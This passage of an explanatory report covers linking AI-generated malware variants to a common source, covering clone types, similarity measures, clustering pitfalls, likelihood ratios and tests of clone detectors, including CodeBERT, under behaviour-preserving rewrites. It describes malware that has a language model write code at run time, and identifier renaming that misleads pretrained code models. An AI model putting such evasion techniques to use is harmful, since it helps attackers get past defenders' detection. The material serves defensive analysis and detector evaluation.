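# Linking AI-generated code variants to a common source when their surface features are randomized

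## What it means to link code variants, and the tools for comparing them

Malware analysts sort malicious programs into families that descend from the same code, usually by finding stretches of code that the programs share. A detection rule for one member of a family often catches the others, and a family that turns up in two break-ins suggests that the same people were behind both. Large language models make programs harder to sort this way. A model that receives the same request a hundred times can write a hundred programs that do the same job with different names, different structure and sometimes a different algorithm. Such programs are *variants* of one another. A set of variants that come from the same code, the same prompt or the same operator is a *variant family*.

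A signature is a fixed pattern, such as a short sequence of instructions, that marks one known piece of malware. *Metamorphic Malware Evolution* (2024) describes how an antivirus scanner compares each file with a database of signatures and flags any file that contains one. According to *Malware Detection Using Dynamic Birthmarks* (2019), antivirus products rely on this method more than any other because it is fast and raises few false alarms. It works as long as attackers send the same code to many victims. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype in which an openly available language model writes all the malicious code during the attack. Each victim can therefore get code written for their machine, and a signature from one victim's copy may not match another's.

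Malware with part of this design already exists. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes HONESTCUE, a program that Google's analysts observed in September 2025. It sends a fixed prompt to Google's Gemini model over the internet and receives source code in reply. It then compiles the code and runs it in memory, so the model-written stage leaves no file on disk.

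How common such malware appears to be depends on where the samples come from. Arctic Wolf, a security company, gathered 22,331 files with signs of AI involvement from malware collections between February 2025 and February 2026. Signature-based antivirus products detected nothing in 39% of them at the time of collection. Some of those files may have gone undetected because they were harmless, as Arctic Wolf also found samples that crash before any malicious step runs. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers 405 samples. Only 12 of them had appeared on computers protected by the company's endpoint product. Most of the AI malware that Unit 42 studied was demonstration code, security testing or researchers' submissions.

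### Shared function, shared generator, prompt lineage

An analyst who says that two programs "belong together" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning may be worthless for another. The weakest link is *shared function*, which means that the programs do the same thing. Thousands of programmers have written a routine that sums a list, and their routines share nothing else. Shared function may be enough for someone who defends a company's computers, because a rule that stops any program from encrypting every document on a disk works no matter who wrote the program.

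A stronger link is a *shared generator*, meaning that the same language model wrote both programs. A model provider wants to establish this early, to learn whether misuse ran through its service. The link is much less useful to an incident investigator, who wants to know whether one group carried out two attacks. Arctic Wolf found that a model leaves the same traces, such as its habits of style and structure, whether the user is a state-sponsored group or a petty criminal, so two attackers who use the same model look more alike than they are.

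*Prompt lineage* links programs generated from the same prompt or from successive edits of it. This is closer to what the investigator wants, because probably only a few people use any one long, unusual prompt, though people can copy and sell prompts as they do code. A provider that keeps records could also connect the prompt to an account. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) proposes that providers monitor the requests they receive, but notes that an attacker who runs an open model on private hardware sends the provider no requests.

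Investigators combine these links with evidence from outside the code. Google's analysts concluded that HONESTCUE was probably the work of one person or a small group because the code changed in small steps from one sample to the next, the architecture stayed consistent, and a single user had submitted the samples to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. They had not tied the malware to any group they already tracked.

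### Malware that rewrites itself

Malware that changes its own appearance is much older than language models. A *polymorphic* program encrypts its main body with a new key for each copy, so the stored bytes differ every time. The short routine that decrypts the body could serve as a signature, so the program changes that routine too, as *Van Wijngaarden grammars, metamorphism and K-ary malwares* (2010) explains. The first known example was 1260, which Mark Washburn wrote in 1990, according to *Evolution and Detection of Polymorphic and Metamorphic Malwares* (2014). The body must still decrypt itself in memory before it can run, and *A Survey of Stealth Malware* (2016) notes that a scanner can then match it as usual. A *metamorphic* program avoids this by rewriting its whole body in each generation. The engine in the MetaPHOR worm, for instance, translates the program into an intermediate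 form and applies a formal grammar, a finite set of rewriting rules, to produce the next version.

Writers do not always distinguish polymorphism from metamorphism. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), an entry in a standard catalogue of attack techniques, treats the two terms as synonyms. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) calls the variation in a model's output "polymorphism" but grants that it is closer to metamorphism.

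Code written by a language model differs from both because it has neither a constant body that a scanner can detect after decryption nor a fixed set of rewriting rules. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* observes that even sophisticated metamorphic engines tend to follow set rules, whereas a model's rewriting does not, which makes signatures harder to build. Augusto (2026), in *Metamorphism*, shows how such rules can help detection. If a grammar generates every version of a virus, a scanner able to decide which programs the grammar can produce would recognise the entire family.

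The larger difference is in descent. Augusto restates a definition by Fred Cohen, an early theorist of computer viruses, under which one virus evolves into another when a chain of copies leads from the first to the second. Model-written variants do not need such a chain. A model can write each one from the same English description without ever having the previous one as input, in which case the description is their common ancestor. When Hortea and colleagues had a model do this, the programs differed in algorithm as well as in layout.

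### One function as four kinds of clone

Software engineers have long searched large codebases for duplicated code, since a bug in one copy is probably in the others. They call a pair of similar fragments a *code clone* and sort clones into four types. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) gives the standard definitions, which are easiest to follow on an example. This Python function adds up the even numbers in a list:

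```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

It is about as short as a clone can be. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) puts the smallest recognisable clone at six lines or 50 tokens, and this one has six lines. A *Type 1* clone differs only in comments, blank lines and spacing:

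```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0             # running sum

    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:    # keep even numbers
            total += n

    return total
```

In a *Type 2* clone the names change as well, but the structure stays the same:

```python
def f(xs):
    acc = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            acc += x
    return acc
```

A *Type 3* clone has statements added, removed or modified. Here the test looks for odd numbers and skips them:

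```python
def f(xs):
    acc = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x % 2 != 0:
            continue
        acc += x
    return acc
```

A *Type 4* clone does the same job with different code altogether. This version has no loop. It deals with the first number and calls itself on the rest of the list:

```python
def f(xs):
    if not xs:
        return 0
    first = xs[0] * (1 - xs[0] % 2)
    return first + f(xs[1:])
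```

*How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) notes that no formal definition of a clone exists and that definitions of the four types vary. For Type 2, *Detecting Essence Code Clones* mentions only changed names, while Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, also allow changed literal values, meaning the constants in the code. Under that wider definition, replacing the 2 in the example with a 3 yields a Type 2 clone that looks almost identical but does a different job, summing multiples of three.

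Types 3 and 4 are even less clearly defined, because researchers disagree about how much syntax a Type 3 pair must share and how closely a Type 4 pair must agree in function. Some benchmarks put the doubtful pairs, those with a similarity below 0.5, into a joint class of weak Type 3 and Type 4 clones. Whether two functions do the same thing also depends on which inputs count. In the example, the recursive version gives the same sum as the original on short lists of whole numbers, but on a list of several thousand, Python with its default settings stops it with an error because it calls itself too many times.

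### Five ways to compare code, and what each ignores

The simplest method compares *tokens*, the words and symbols of a program, such as names, numbers, operators and brackets. The original function has 26 tokens. The comparison ignores layout and comments, so a Type 1 clone matches perfectly. Nine of the 26 tokens are names, so the Type 2 clone matches the original at only 17 positions. Many tools therefore replace every name with a placeholder before comparing, which makes the match perfect again. Tools that also replace constants can't distinguish a sum of even numbers from a sum of multiples of three. Token comparison also ignores nesting, and a modest reordering can spoil the match.

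An *abstract syntax tree* (AST) records the nesting in a program. A compiler or parser builds it with the function at the root, its statements as branches, and the names and numbers as leaves. The *tree edit distance* between two programs is the least number of node insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. In simplified form, the tree for the line `total += n` has three nodes, a `+=` with `total` and `n` beneath it. The equivalent line `total = total + n` has five, an `=` above `total` and a `+`, and the `+` above another `total` and `n`. Turning the first tree into the second takes one relabelling and two insertions, a distance of 3. Hortea and colleagues divide by the number of nodes in the larger tree to get a scale from 0 to 1. Here that gives 3/5, or 0.6, a large distance for two lines with the same effect. A syntax tree leaves out layout and comments,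 and the comparison doesn't account for what the code means when it runs.

Graphs come closer to capturing what code does. A *control-flow graph* has a node for each block of instructions that always run together and an arrow for each possible jump between blocks. The original function and its Type 3 clone have graphs of the same shape, a loop with a fork inside it. One side of the fork passes through the addition, and the other goes straight back to the top of the loop. The recursive version has a fork but no loop. The shape doesn't show what happens inside a block, however, so a function that counts the even numbers instead of adding them has the same graph as the original.

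A *data-flow graph* has an arrow from each place where a program sets a value to each place that uses it. It omits names and the order of independent statements. In its pure form it does not show which test controls which step, so a function that sums the odd numbers has the same graph as one that sums the even ones. Program dependence graphs, which the detector CCGraph matches, add this control information to data flow.

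In the fourth method a neural network learns what to compare. It turns a piece of code into a *code embedding*, a list of numbers, and training should give similar programs nearby lists. The usual measure between two lists *a* and *b* is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them:

distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the fraction is 24/25 and the distance is 0.04. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the distance is 0, because cosine distance ignores length and counts only direction. It is harder to say what the network itself ignores, because that depends on its training. CodeBERT learned from code together with ordinary language, and GraphCodeBERT also uses data flow, yet Xu and colleagues cite work in which well-chosen new variable names were enough to mislead both. A network also accepts only so much text at once, so Hortea and colleagues cut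 long scripts into blocks of 1,500 characters and averaged the blocks' embeddings, which discards the order of the blocks.

The last method compares *run-time behaviour*, meaning the outputs a program gives for chosen inputs, or the files it opens, the processes it starts and the servers it contacts. All five versions of the example return 6 for the list 1, 2, 4. This method suits defenders. When Arctic Wolf ran AI-assisted samples in a laboratory, they left observable traces at several points in their execution. But comparing behaviour ignores how the code is written, and so loses nearly all the evidence about who or what wrote it. It also covers only what the program did during the test, so testing the recursive version on three numbers would not show that it fails on a long list.

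### From distances to groups, and how to score a link

Once an investigator has the distances between files, *clustering* can group the files from those distances alone, without labels. Hortea and colleagues use DBSCAN, a density-based method with two settings, a radius and a minimum number of items. An item is a core item if at least that many items, including itself, lie within the radius. A cluster includes everything within the radius of its core items, and it grows whenever one of those neighbours is also a core item. Items outside the radius of every core item are *noise*, and DBSCAN leaves them ungrouped.

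Suppose six programs differ in only one measurable respect, which places them on a line at 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.95. With a radius of 0.06 and a minimum of three programs, the program at 0.15 is a core, since it has a neighbour on either side, and the first three programs form a cluster. The other three are noise, including the two at 0.60 and 0.65, which are as close together as adjacent programs in the cluster. With a radius of 0.42, all six programs fall into one cluster. Hortea and colleagues choose the radius by trying values from 0.05 to 0.90 and keeping the one that separates the clusters best. Noise therefore means that a program has too few close neighbours at a given radius and under a given measure of distance, which does not prove that it has a separate origin.

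To test a method, researchers run it on programs whose origins they already know and count its mistakes. *Precision* is the share of reported links that are real. *Recall* is the share of real links that the method reports. If a collection holds 100 linked pairs and a tool reports 80 pairs, of which 60 are right, its precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and its recall 60/100, or 0.60. The *F1 score* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

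F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 here is 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool cannot get a high F1 by reporting every pair as a link. The score applies only to the code in the test, and many clone detectors with an F1 above 90% score much lower once someone rewrites the programs.

A tool's precision also depends on how rare real links are. A thousand files make 499,500 pairs. If 20 of the files belong to one variant family and the rest are unrelated, only 190 pairs are real links. A tool that finds all 190 and wrongly links 1% of the other pairs will report nearly 5,000 false links, and its precision will be under 4%. On a test set with 190 linked and 190 unlinked pairs, the same tool would report about two false links and have a precision of 99%.

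## What similarity can and cannot prove in principle

A more accurate tool would produce fewer false links than the one in that example, but no tool can be right about every pair of programs, even if it only has to judge whether the two do the same thing. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *undecidable* when no program can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the question of whether a program will finish running on a particular input. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, generalises this to any question about what a program does, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

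No tool can always tell whether two programs behave alike, because such a tool would solve the halting problem. For any program P and input x, we can write one program that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then prints 0, and another that simply prints 0. These two programs behave alike if P finishes on x and differ if it doesn't, so a tool that could always compare programs correctly would also determine whether P finishes.

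Fred Cohen obtained comparable results for viruses in the 1980s. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that puts a "possibly evolved" copy of itself into other programs, so the definition covers variants. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Cohen argued that perfect detection is impossible. If a detector never erred, one could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other files only if the result is "not a virus", which would make either result wrong. According to *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis* (Selçuk, Orhan and Batur), Franz Steinparz later found a small gap, since the argument fails if the detector is itself a virus. Cohen also gave a more formal proof that starts from the halting problem.

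Cohen applied the same argument to variants. Two versions of a virus can each run an equivalence test on the pair, then print different things if the test finds them equivalent and do the same thing if it finds them different. The test is wrong either way, so no test can decide equivalence for every pair of versions, even when both come from one program. In 2000, David Chess and Steve White went further and showed that for some self-modifying viruses, nobody can write a detector free of false alarms, even with a fully analysed sample of the virus.

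### Why good methods remain possible

These proofs rule out a tool that always returns an answer and is always right. A tool that sometimes returns "don't know", or makes occasional mistakes, is still possible. Selçuk and colleagues describe one from 2005 by Mihai Christodorescu and others. It compares a program with handwritten templates of malicious behaviour, such as mass mailing, and returns either "yes" or "don't know". In the test, it detected all 14 variants of the email worms Netsky and Bagle, but missed seven variants of a third worm, Sober, because of a limitation in the prototype. It raised no false alarms on harmless programs, though it could not process about 2% of them.

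Limits on time or memory also change the problem. Selçuk and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Jean-Marie Borello and Ludovic Mé that whether one program is a metamorphic variant of another is decidable but *NP-complete*. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem quickly, but typical cases can still be easy. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) concludes that researchers should redefine the problem and look for solutions that work well in practice.

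The undecidability of program equivalence is the smaller obstacle to establishing common origin, because even a perfect equivalence test would show only that two programs do the same thing. Lineage depends on how a program was created, so an analyst who has only the code must infer it from probabilities.

### Weighing a match against coincidence

Forensic scientists make the same kind of inference when they compare a trace from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect. They express the strength of a match as a *likelihood ratio*, which Vergeer (2026), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, defines as the ratio of the probabilities of the evidence under two competing hypotheses. For two pieces of code it takes this form:

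likelihood ratio = P(observed similarity, given shared lineage) / P(observed similarity, given two strangers with the same task)

Multiplying this ratio by the odds of shared lineage before the comparison gives the odds after it. Vergeer illustrates this with DNA. If two samples share a profile that a fraction γ of the population has, the ratio is 1/γ, so a match on a profile that one person in a thousand has multiplies the odds of a common source by 1,000.

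Some matches are much stronger evidence of a common source than others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 95% of program pairs with a shared lineage score above 0.8 on some similarity measure, but so do 60% of pairs written independently for the same routine task, such as reading a settings file. A score above 0.8 then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. Suppose also that both programs contain the same misspelt error message, which happens in half of the pairs with a shared lineage but in only one in 10,000 independently written pairs. The misspelling has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.0001, or 5,000.

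In the collection of a thousand files from the previous section, 190 of the 499,500 pairs were real links, so the odds for a randomly chosen pair are about 1 to 2,600. The high score improves them only to about 1 to 1,700. The misspelling brings them to nearly 2 to 1, a probability of about 66%. That is not proof, and an investigator would want a second odd detail. The two ratios multiply only if the details are independent, and they may not be if the same habit produced both.

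IBM used the order in which code saved and restored registers, the processor's small storage slots, to prove in court that the built-in software of its PC-AT computer had been illegally copied, according to *Detecting Software Theft via Whole Program Path Birthmarks* (Myles and Collberg, 2004). Many orders usually work equally well, so independent programmers have little reason to choose the same one. A watermark deliberately adds such a detail to the code, and its designer can calculate the chance of an accidental match in advance.

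Small tasks leave much less room for such details. Myles and Collberg compared recursive and iterative programs for two textbook problems, factorials and Fibonacci numbers. They used four earlier measures that examine a program's text without running it, such as the classes it uses or the constants it starts with. Seven of the eight comparisons gave 100% similarity, although the two versions solved the problem differently. Their own measure, which records the path a program takes as it runs, gave 50% for the factorial programs and 7% for the Fibonacci programs.

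Code from a language model should be compared with programs that unrelated people got from the same model, because Arctic Wolf found that a model leaves the same traces whoever uses it. Suppose a certain comment style appears in one human-written program in 10,000 but in a third of the programs that one model writes. A match on that style is strong evidence of a shared generator. It is weak evidence of a shared prompt or operator, because two programs from that model are at most three times as likely to match if they share one as if they don't. Hortea and colleagues generated one program many times from one prompt, which measures how often programs from a common source match. Measuring how often unrelated programs match requires programs that unconnected people got from the same model for the same task.

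Most of the tools in the previous section report a distance and ignore rarity. *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* shows that a score based only on similarity is unsuitable for calculating a likelihood ratio, because the calculation must also account for how typical the sample is of the relevant population. Vergeer disagrees that examiners should abandon such scores. He finds that they still improve on the prior odds alone when calibrated on realistic data, and that they are the easiest systems to build, although the least informative. His analysis covers comparisons with a known reference, such as a suspect's DNA, but not comparisons between two traces of unknown origin. Two malware samples from different break-ins are usually both of unknown origin, so his ranking may not apply to them.

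Low similarity is also weaker evidence of separate origins than it looks. Myles and Collberg ran a small Java program through automatic rewriting tools that preserve behaviour, and on one of the four older measures, the similarity between the original and the rewritten copy fell from 100% to 1%. Where attackers rewrite their code, related and unrelated programs can both score low, and the likelihood ratio for a low score moves towards 1. Cohen noted in 1984 that an attacker who knows a detection threshold can keep a virus within it. A ratio measured on earlier samples may therefore not hold once attackers know the test.

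### How scattered errors merge whole families

Analysts usually want to sort a whole collection rather than link a single pair. In a hypothetical example, a collection holds 100 families of 100 samples each, and a matcher finds 90% of the true pairs and wrongly matches 0.1% of the unrelated ones. The collection contains 495,000 true pairs (4,950 per family) and 49.5 million pairs that cross families. The matcher therefore reports 445,500 true links and 49,500 false ones. Its precision is 90%, which would look respectable in a published test.

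Suppose 10,000 samples come from 100 families of equal size, and a matcher wrongly links one in every 1,000 pairs of samples from different families. Each pair of families then gets ten false links on average. If the errors fall at random, the chance that a given pair of families gets none is about 1 in 22,000. *Transitive closure* puts two samples in the same cluster whenever a chain of links connects them, so all 10,000 samples end up in one cluster, where only 1% of the pairs come from the same family. Even with a false-match rate of one in a million, about 63 of the 100 families would still have a false link to at least one other.

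People who clean up databases know this failure well, because they have to decide which records describe the same person or business. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) gives an example of three records for restaurants called Sakura Sushi. A sparse record matches both the Portland restaurant and the Seattle one, so transitive closure merges all three, although the matcher never compared the Portland and Seattle records directly.

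*Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) describes *centre clustering*, which limits the damage. It picks some samples as centres and admits another sample to a cluster only if that sample has a direct link to the centre. In the example, a centre has about 89 links to its own family and ten to strangers. About a tenth of the cluster is then wrong, but the strangers' relatives are not admitted through them. The method also fragments families, because relatives that the matcher missed start clusters of their own. *Merge-centre* clustering repairs this by joining two clusters when one sample has links to both centres. That rule is too loose here, because with one centre per family, about one in six pairs of families would contain such a sample, which is enough to merge everything again.

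*Correlation clustering* also counts missing links. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes it as looking for the grouping that maximizes the number of links inside clusters plus the number of non-links between them. Merging two of the example's families would gain ten links and lose about 9,990 non-links, so they stay apart. Finding the best grouping is computationally hard, so practitioners use approximations. *Markov clustering* simulates random walks along the links. About nine in ten links from any sample lead to a relative, so a walk tends to stay within one family. The method repeatedly reinforces the likelier paths until the network separates into clusters.

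Another approach is to compare records across two clusters before merging them. *Entity Resolution in Practice* does this, starting from centre-based clusters. On a set of records about settlements, the comparison raised the F1 score from 0.889 to 0.972, while transitive closure lowered it to 0.771. Transitive closure helped on datasets where the matcher made few false matches.

All these rules work best when false links are scattered, but in real malware they often are not. *Family Ties* (Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues, 2025) compared 79,993 labelled Windows samples with ssdeep, a tool that gives similar files similar codes, and put samples in the same cluster if a chain of links connected them. Overall precision was 0.967, yet nine of the ten largest clusters mixed families. In six of the nine, this was probably because the samples had gone through the same packaging tool, such as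 an installer or a compressor. One cluster held 173 samples from 19 families, all built with a program that turns scripts into executable files. In two other clusters, the family labels were wrong.

When a shared tool makes most samples in two families match, the links between the families are as dense as the links within them, so a clustering rule that uses only links cannot separate the families. Treating the tool as a common trait, with a likelihood ratio near 1, fixes this. Two unrelated people who ask the same model for the same routine program could produce dense false links in the same way.

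### What a convincing study needs

Courts have had similar trouble with bite marks and other pattern evidence. PCAST, a council of science advisers to the US president, concluded that the only way to validate a comparison method that relies on human judgement is to measure how often examiners get the right answer. *White House Report Concludes That Bite Mark Analysis Is Junk Science* (The Intercept, 2016) quotes the council's 2016 report, which called a claim of similarity "scientifically meaningless" without suitable estimates of accuracy. Automatic code comparison also needs to be tested by measuring how often it gets the right answer.

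A study that compares variants only with one another can measure how often a method links programs from a common source, but not how often it wrongly links unrelated ones. It therefore needs unrelated programs as controls, including some that do the same job as the variants. Controls that do other jobs make the test too easy, because any measure sensitive to function will separate them from the variants. Researchers at Saarland University tested the method in *A Dynamic Birthmark for Java*, which compares the sequences of library calls that programs make, on six different programs that read PNG image files. Of the 15 pairs, 14 had similarity scores below 0.10 and the other scored 0.25. These results suggest that larger programs differ more than textbook exercises do, but they don't show how much one model's programs for the same task would differ.

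The study must also state its false-match rate and include enough controls to support it. If a method makes no false matches in *n* independent comparisons, that shows only, with 95% confidence, that its false-match rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 unrelated pairs without an error, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million. Pairs that share a program are not independent, because one unusual program among a thousand affects all 999 pairs that include it.

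The make-up of the test set matters as much as its size. *On Challenges in Evaluating Malware Clustering* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2010) re-examined a clustering method that had an F1 score of 0.956 on 2,658 malware samples. Three plagiarism detectors not designed for malware scored between 0.943 and 0.960 on the same samples. On a new set of 1,114 samples, the original method's score fell to 0.630, and the two plagiarism detectors that the researchers could run on that set scored slightly lower.

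One reason seems to be that two families made up three quarters of the first set. When Li and colleagues cut both families to 200 samples, the original method's score fell to 0.815. They give an example with eight samples. If the true families have seven members and one, any split into seven and one, even a guess, has a precision of at least 7/8. If the true families have four members each, a split into two fours can have a precision as low as 4/8. A high score on a few large families may therefore be due in large part to chance, and Li and colleagues recommend testing on collections with a variety of family sizes.

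## Tests of source-code clone detectors under controlled rewriting

Researchers have tested clone detectors on labelled pairs of programs for years, and some have repeated the tests after rewriting the code. These tests include the unrelated pairs that a convincing study needs, but their labels show whether two programs do the same thing, regardless of whether they came from the same source. In two of the three collections in the largest test, any two programs that solve the same contest problem count as clones, whoever wrote them.

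### How clone detectors work

Most detectors compute a score for two code fragments and classify them as clones if the score exceeds a threshold. Detectors differ in the form of the code they use to compute the score.

*Token detectors* analyze a program's tokens. SourcererCC directly compares the tokens of two code fragments. Toma computes token similarities and feeds them to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. CC2Vec trains a neural network on the tokens and their types.

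*Tree detectors* work on the abstract syntax tree. Deep trees are hard for a neural network to learn from because the training signal fades as it passes through many levels. *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality* (Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how the detector ASTNN avoids this by cutting the tree into small pieces and encoding each one separately. ASTNN combines the sequence of encodings into one list of numbers for the whole fragment. It then subtracts one fragment's list from the other's, and a final layer turns the difference into a probability that the two are clones. The later detectors xASTNN and DSFM also encode parts of the tree, and DSFM models how those parts interact.

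*Graph detectors* add information about how a program runs. FA-AST, for example, adds control-flow and data-flow edges to the syntax tree and trains a neural network on the resulting graph.

*Pretrained code models* learn general patterns from a large body of code before they are trained to find clones. CodeBERT reads two code fragments as one text with a separator between them, and a small classifier on top labels the pair "clone" or "non-clone". GraphCodeBERT also takes the code's data flow as input.

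*Prompt-based detectors* need no training on clones. A user gives a general language model two code fragments and asks for a yes or no on whether they perform similar tasks. Unstable answers would be useless as evidence. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) reports that temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, has little effect on the consistency of the answers or on F1.

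### Fifty-one operators and fourteen detectors

Xu and colleagues built 51 operators, which are small rules that change code but preserve its behaviour. For example, one renames a variable, one writes 5 as 2 + 3, and one replaces one type of loop with another. Nine operators change names and constants, 20 change statements, and 22 change conditionals and loops.

Even simple rewriting rules can break a program. In many languages, a `for` loop updates its counter after every pass, including passes that `continue` cuts short. If a rewrite turns it into a `while` loop with the update at the end of the body, `continue` skips the update, and the loop may never end. Each operator therefore checks the surrounding code before making a change.

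Xu and colleagues also parsed every rewritten fragment again to confirm that it was valid code. They compiled the complete programs and ran the original and the rewrite of each on the same inputs, comparing printed output, written files and exit status. They found no differences in 383 Java programs on 1,821 inputs, or in 782 C programs on 3,461 inputs. One of the three benchmarks, BigCloneBench, consists of Java methods cut out of larger projects. These can't run alone, so parsing was the only check on them.

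The other two benchmarks are Google Code Jam, a set of Java solutions from Google's programming contest, and OJClone, a set of C solutions to programming problems. In each test pair, Xu and colleagues left the first fragment unchanged and applied all 51 operators to the second wherever they were applicable. They kept the detectors, thresholds and labels the same. At least 94% of the pairs changed in every evaluation.

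The two fragments of a clone pair were different programs before any rewriting, so the test measures whether a rewritten solution still matches someone else's solution to the same problem. Linking a program to its own rewrite should be easier, because the two also share whatever the rewriting operators did not change.

Among the token, tree and graph detectors, 25 combinations of detector and benchmark began with an F1 above 90%. After the rewriting, 21 of them had lost at least 10 percentage points. These results show the range:

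| Detector | Type | Benchmark | F1 before (%) | F1 after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | pretrained, tokens | Google Code Jam | 94.06 | 19.89 |
| DSFM | tree | Google Code Jam | 97.31 | 7.57 |
| FA-AST | graph | Google Code Jam | 99.04 | 43.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | prompt | Google Code Jam | 98.48 | 57.55 |
| Jev | prompt | Google Code Jam | 99.75 | 91.44 |
| CodeBERT | pretrained, tokens | OJClone | 99.70 | 52.93 |
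| xASTNN | tree | OJClone | 99.25 | 90.35 |
| Toma | tokens | BigCloneBench | 94.16 | 0.11 |
| ASTNN | tree | BigCloneBench | 95.89 | 88.64 |

A detector's original score poorly predicted its score after rewriting. On OJClone, CodeBERT and xASTNN were less than half a point apart before rewriting and 37 points apart after. The type of detector did not consistently predict the loss either, since GraphCodeBERT lost less than CodeBERT on BigCloneBench and OJClone but more on Google Code Jam.

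The four prompt-based models lost at most 41 points on Google Code Jam, while every other detector lost at least 52. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B lost about 2 points on that benchmark when Xu and colleagues applied 11 of the operators, and 27 when they applied all 51. On OJClone, it lost only 2 points with all 51.

On BigCloneBench the prompt-based models did badly even on the original code, with F1 scores between 30% and 55%. Some of the fault may lie with the benchmark. According to *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, its semantic clones are pairs of methods that share one listed function, even if they differ greatly overall, and nobody has checked those pairs by hand. Kitsios and colleagues give the example of a method that copies a file to a local folder and another that connects to a remote server, copies a file there and disconnects, which BigCloneBench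 counts as clones. Earlier researchers examined 100 of its file-copying pairs and rejected 86% under a stricter definition, which requires the shared function to be the main or only purpose of both methods. Kitsios and colleagues tested three language models on OJClone, which follows the stricter definition, and got F1 scores of 95% to 99%.

The losses depended heavily on the type of change. Operators that only reorder code moved F1 by less than one point in 27 of 29 evaluations of token, tree and graph detectors. Operators that insert or remove code with no effect, or that replace one construction with another, lowered F1 more than reordering did in every evaluation. On Google Code Jam, CodeBERT lost 74 points to inserting or removing code with no effect, 29 to replacing constructions and almost nothing to reordering.

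Two detectors with equal losses may make different mistakes, and so may one detector under two similar rewrites. Turning `for` loops into `while` loops lowered CodeBERT's score on Google Code Jam by 0.90 points, and turning the same loops into `do-while` loops lowered it by 1.06. Of the pairs newly misclassified under either rewrite, only 38% were newly misclassified under both. A detector that passes a test with one rewriting rule may therefore fail on different programs under a similar rule.

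### Missed clones and false merges

On Google Code Jam, DSFM's recall on clone pairs fell from 95.4% to 4.4%, while the share of unrelated pairs it accepted rose from 0.18% to 2.96%. An analyst who relied on it would see a family of variants as mostly separate files.

ASTNN had the opposite problem on BigCloneBench. Its recall rose to 99.8%, but it also classified 98.6% of non-clone pairs as clones. In clustering, those errors would merge unrelated families.

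This failure does not show in the F1 score. The published error rates imply that about four in five pairs in that test set are clones, so a program that always answered "clone" would score about 88.6%. ASTNN scored 88.64% after the rewriting. ASTNN on BigCloneBench is one of only four combinations of detector and benchmark that began above 90% and lost less than 10 points. Another is xASTNN on the same benchmark, which accepted nearly as many unrelated pairs as ASTNN did.

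ASTNN's score on the original code is also doubtful. The software processes programs in batches and pads the shorter ones with zeros to match the longest. It doesn't mask the padding, so what it computes for a program can depend on the other programs in the batch. When Xu and colleagues fed it one pair at a time, its F1 on the original BigCloneBench code fell from 95.89% to 88.83%, barely above the score for always answering "clone". On Google Code Jam, the same change left the score on the original code unchanged and slightly increased the drop caused by rewriting.

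Likelihood ratios allow a fairer comparison than F1 because they do not depend on how many clones a test set contains. They can be calculated from precision and the share of true clones in the test set. On the original Google Code Jam pairs, CodeBERT was about 85 times as likely to give a "clone" verdict for a true clone as for an unrelated pair, but only about 1.5 times as likely after the rewriting. For ASTNN on the rewritten BigCloneBench pairs, the ratio is 1.01, so a "clone" verdict is almost no evidence that a pair is a true clone.

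Among the prompt-based models, DeepSeek and Jev kept their precision above 98% on Google Code Jam, and their errors were mainly missed clones. GPT-OSS-20B's recall dropped from 98.5% to 63.5%, and it also went from accepting no unrelated pairs to accepting 10% of them.

Small edits can make a clone detector misjudge a program. Xu and colleagues renamed 15 identifiers in one contest program and changed nothing else. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT had each correctly matched that program with 21 others, but after the renaming both rejected all 21 pairs. In another program, they wrapped five integer expressions in arithmetic that left their values unchanged. CodeBERT had correctly rejected 277 of 283 unrelated pairs that included this program, but after the change it rejected only 205.

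Truncation explains some of the errors on rewritten code, but detectors also fail on code they read in full. In this setup, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT read only about the first 400 tokens of each fragment, and rewriting usually makes code longer. On Google Code Jam, rewriting pushed 52% of CodeBERT's inputs past the limit. Among comparable clone pairs that CodeBERT had matched before rewriting, it missed 15.8% when the rewrite crossed the limit and 8.8% when it did not.

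*HyClone* (2025) reports that language models tend to miss semantic clones because differences in syntax bias their answers. It proposes a second check for pairs the model calls non-clones, which runs both fragments on the same test inputs and compares the outputs. This can recover missed clones, but it cannot remove false links because pairs the model accepts are not checked again.

### What a new threshold recovers

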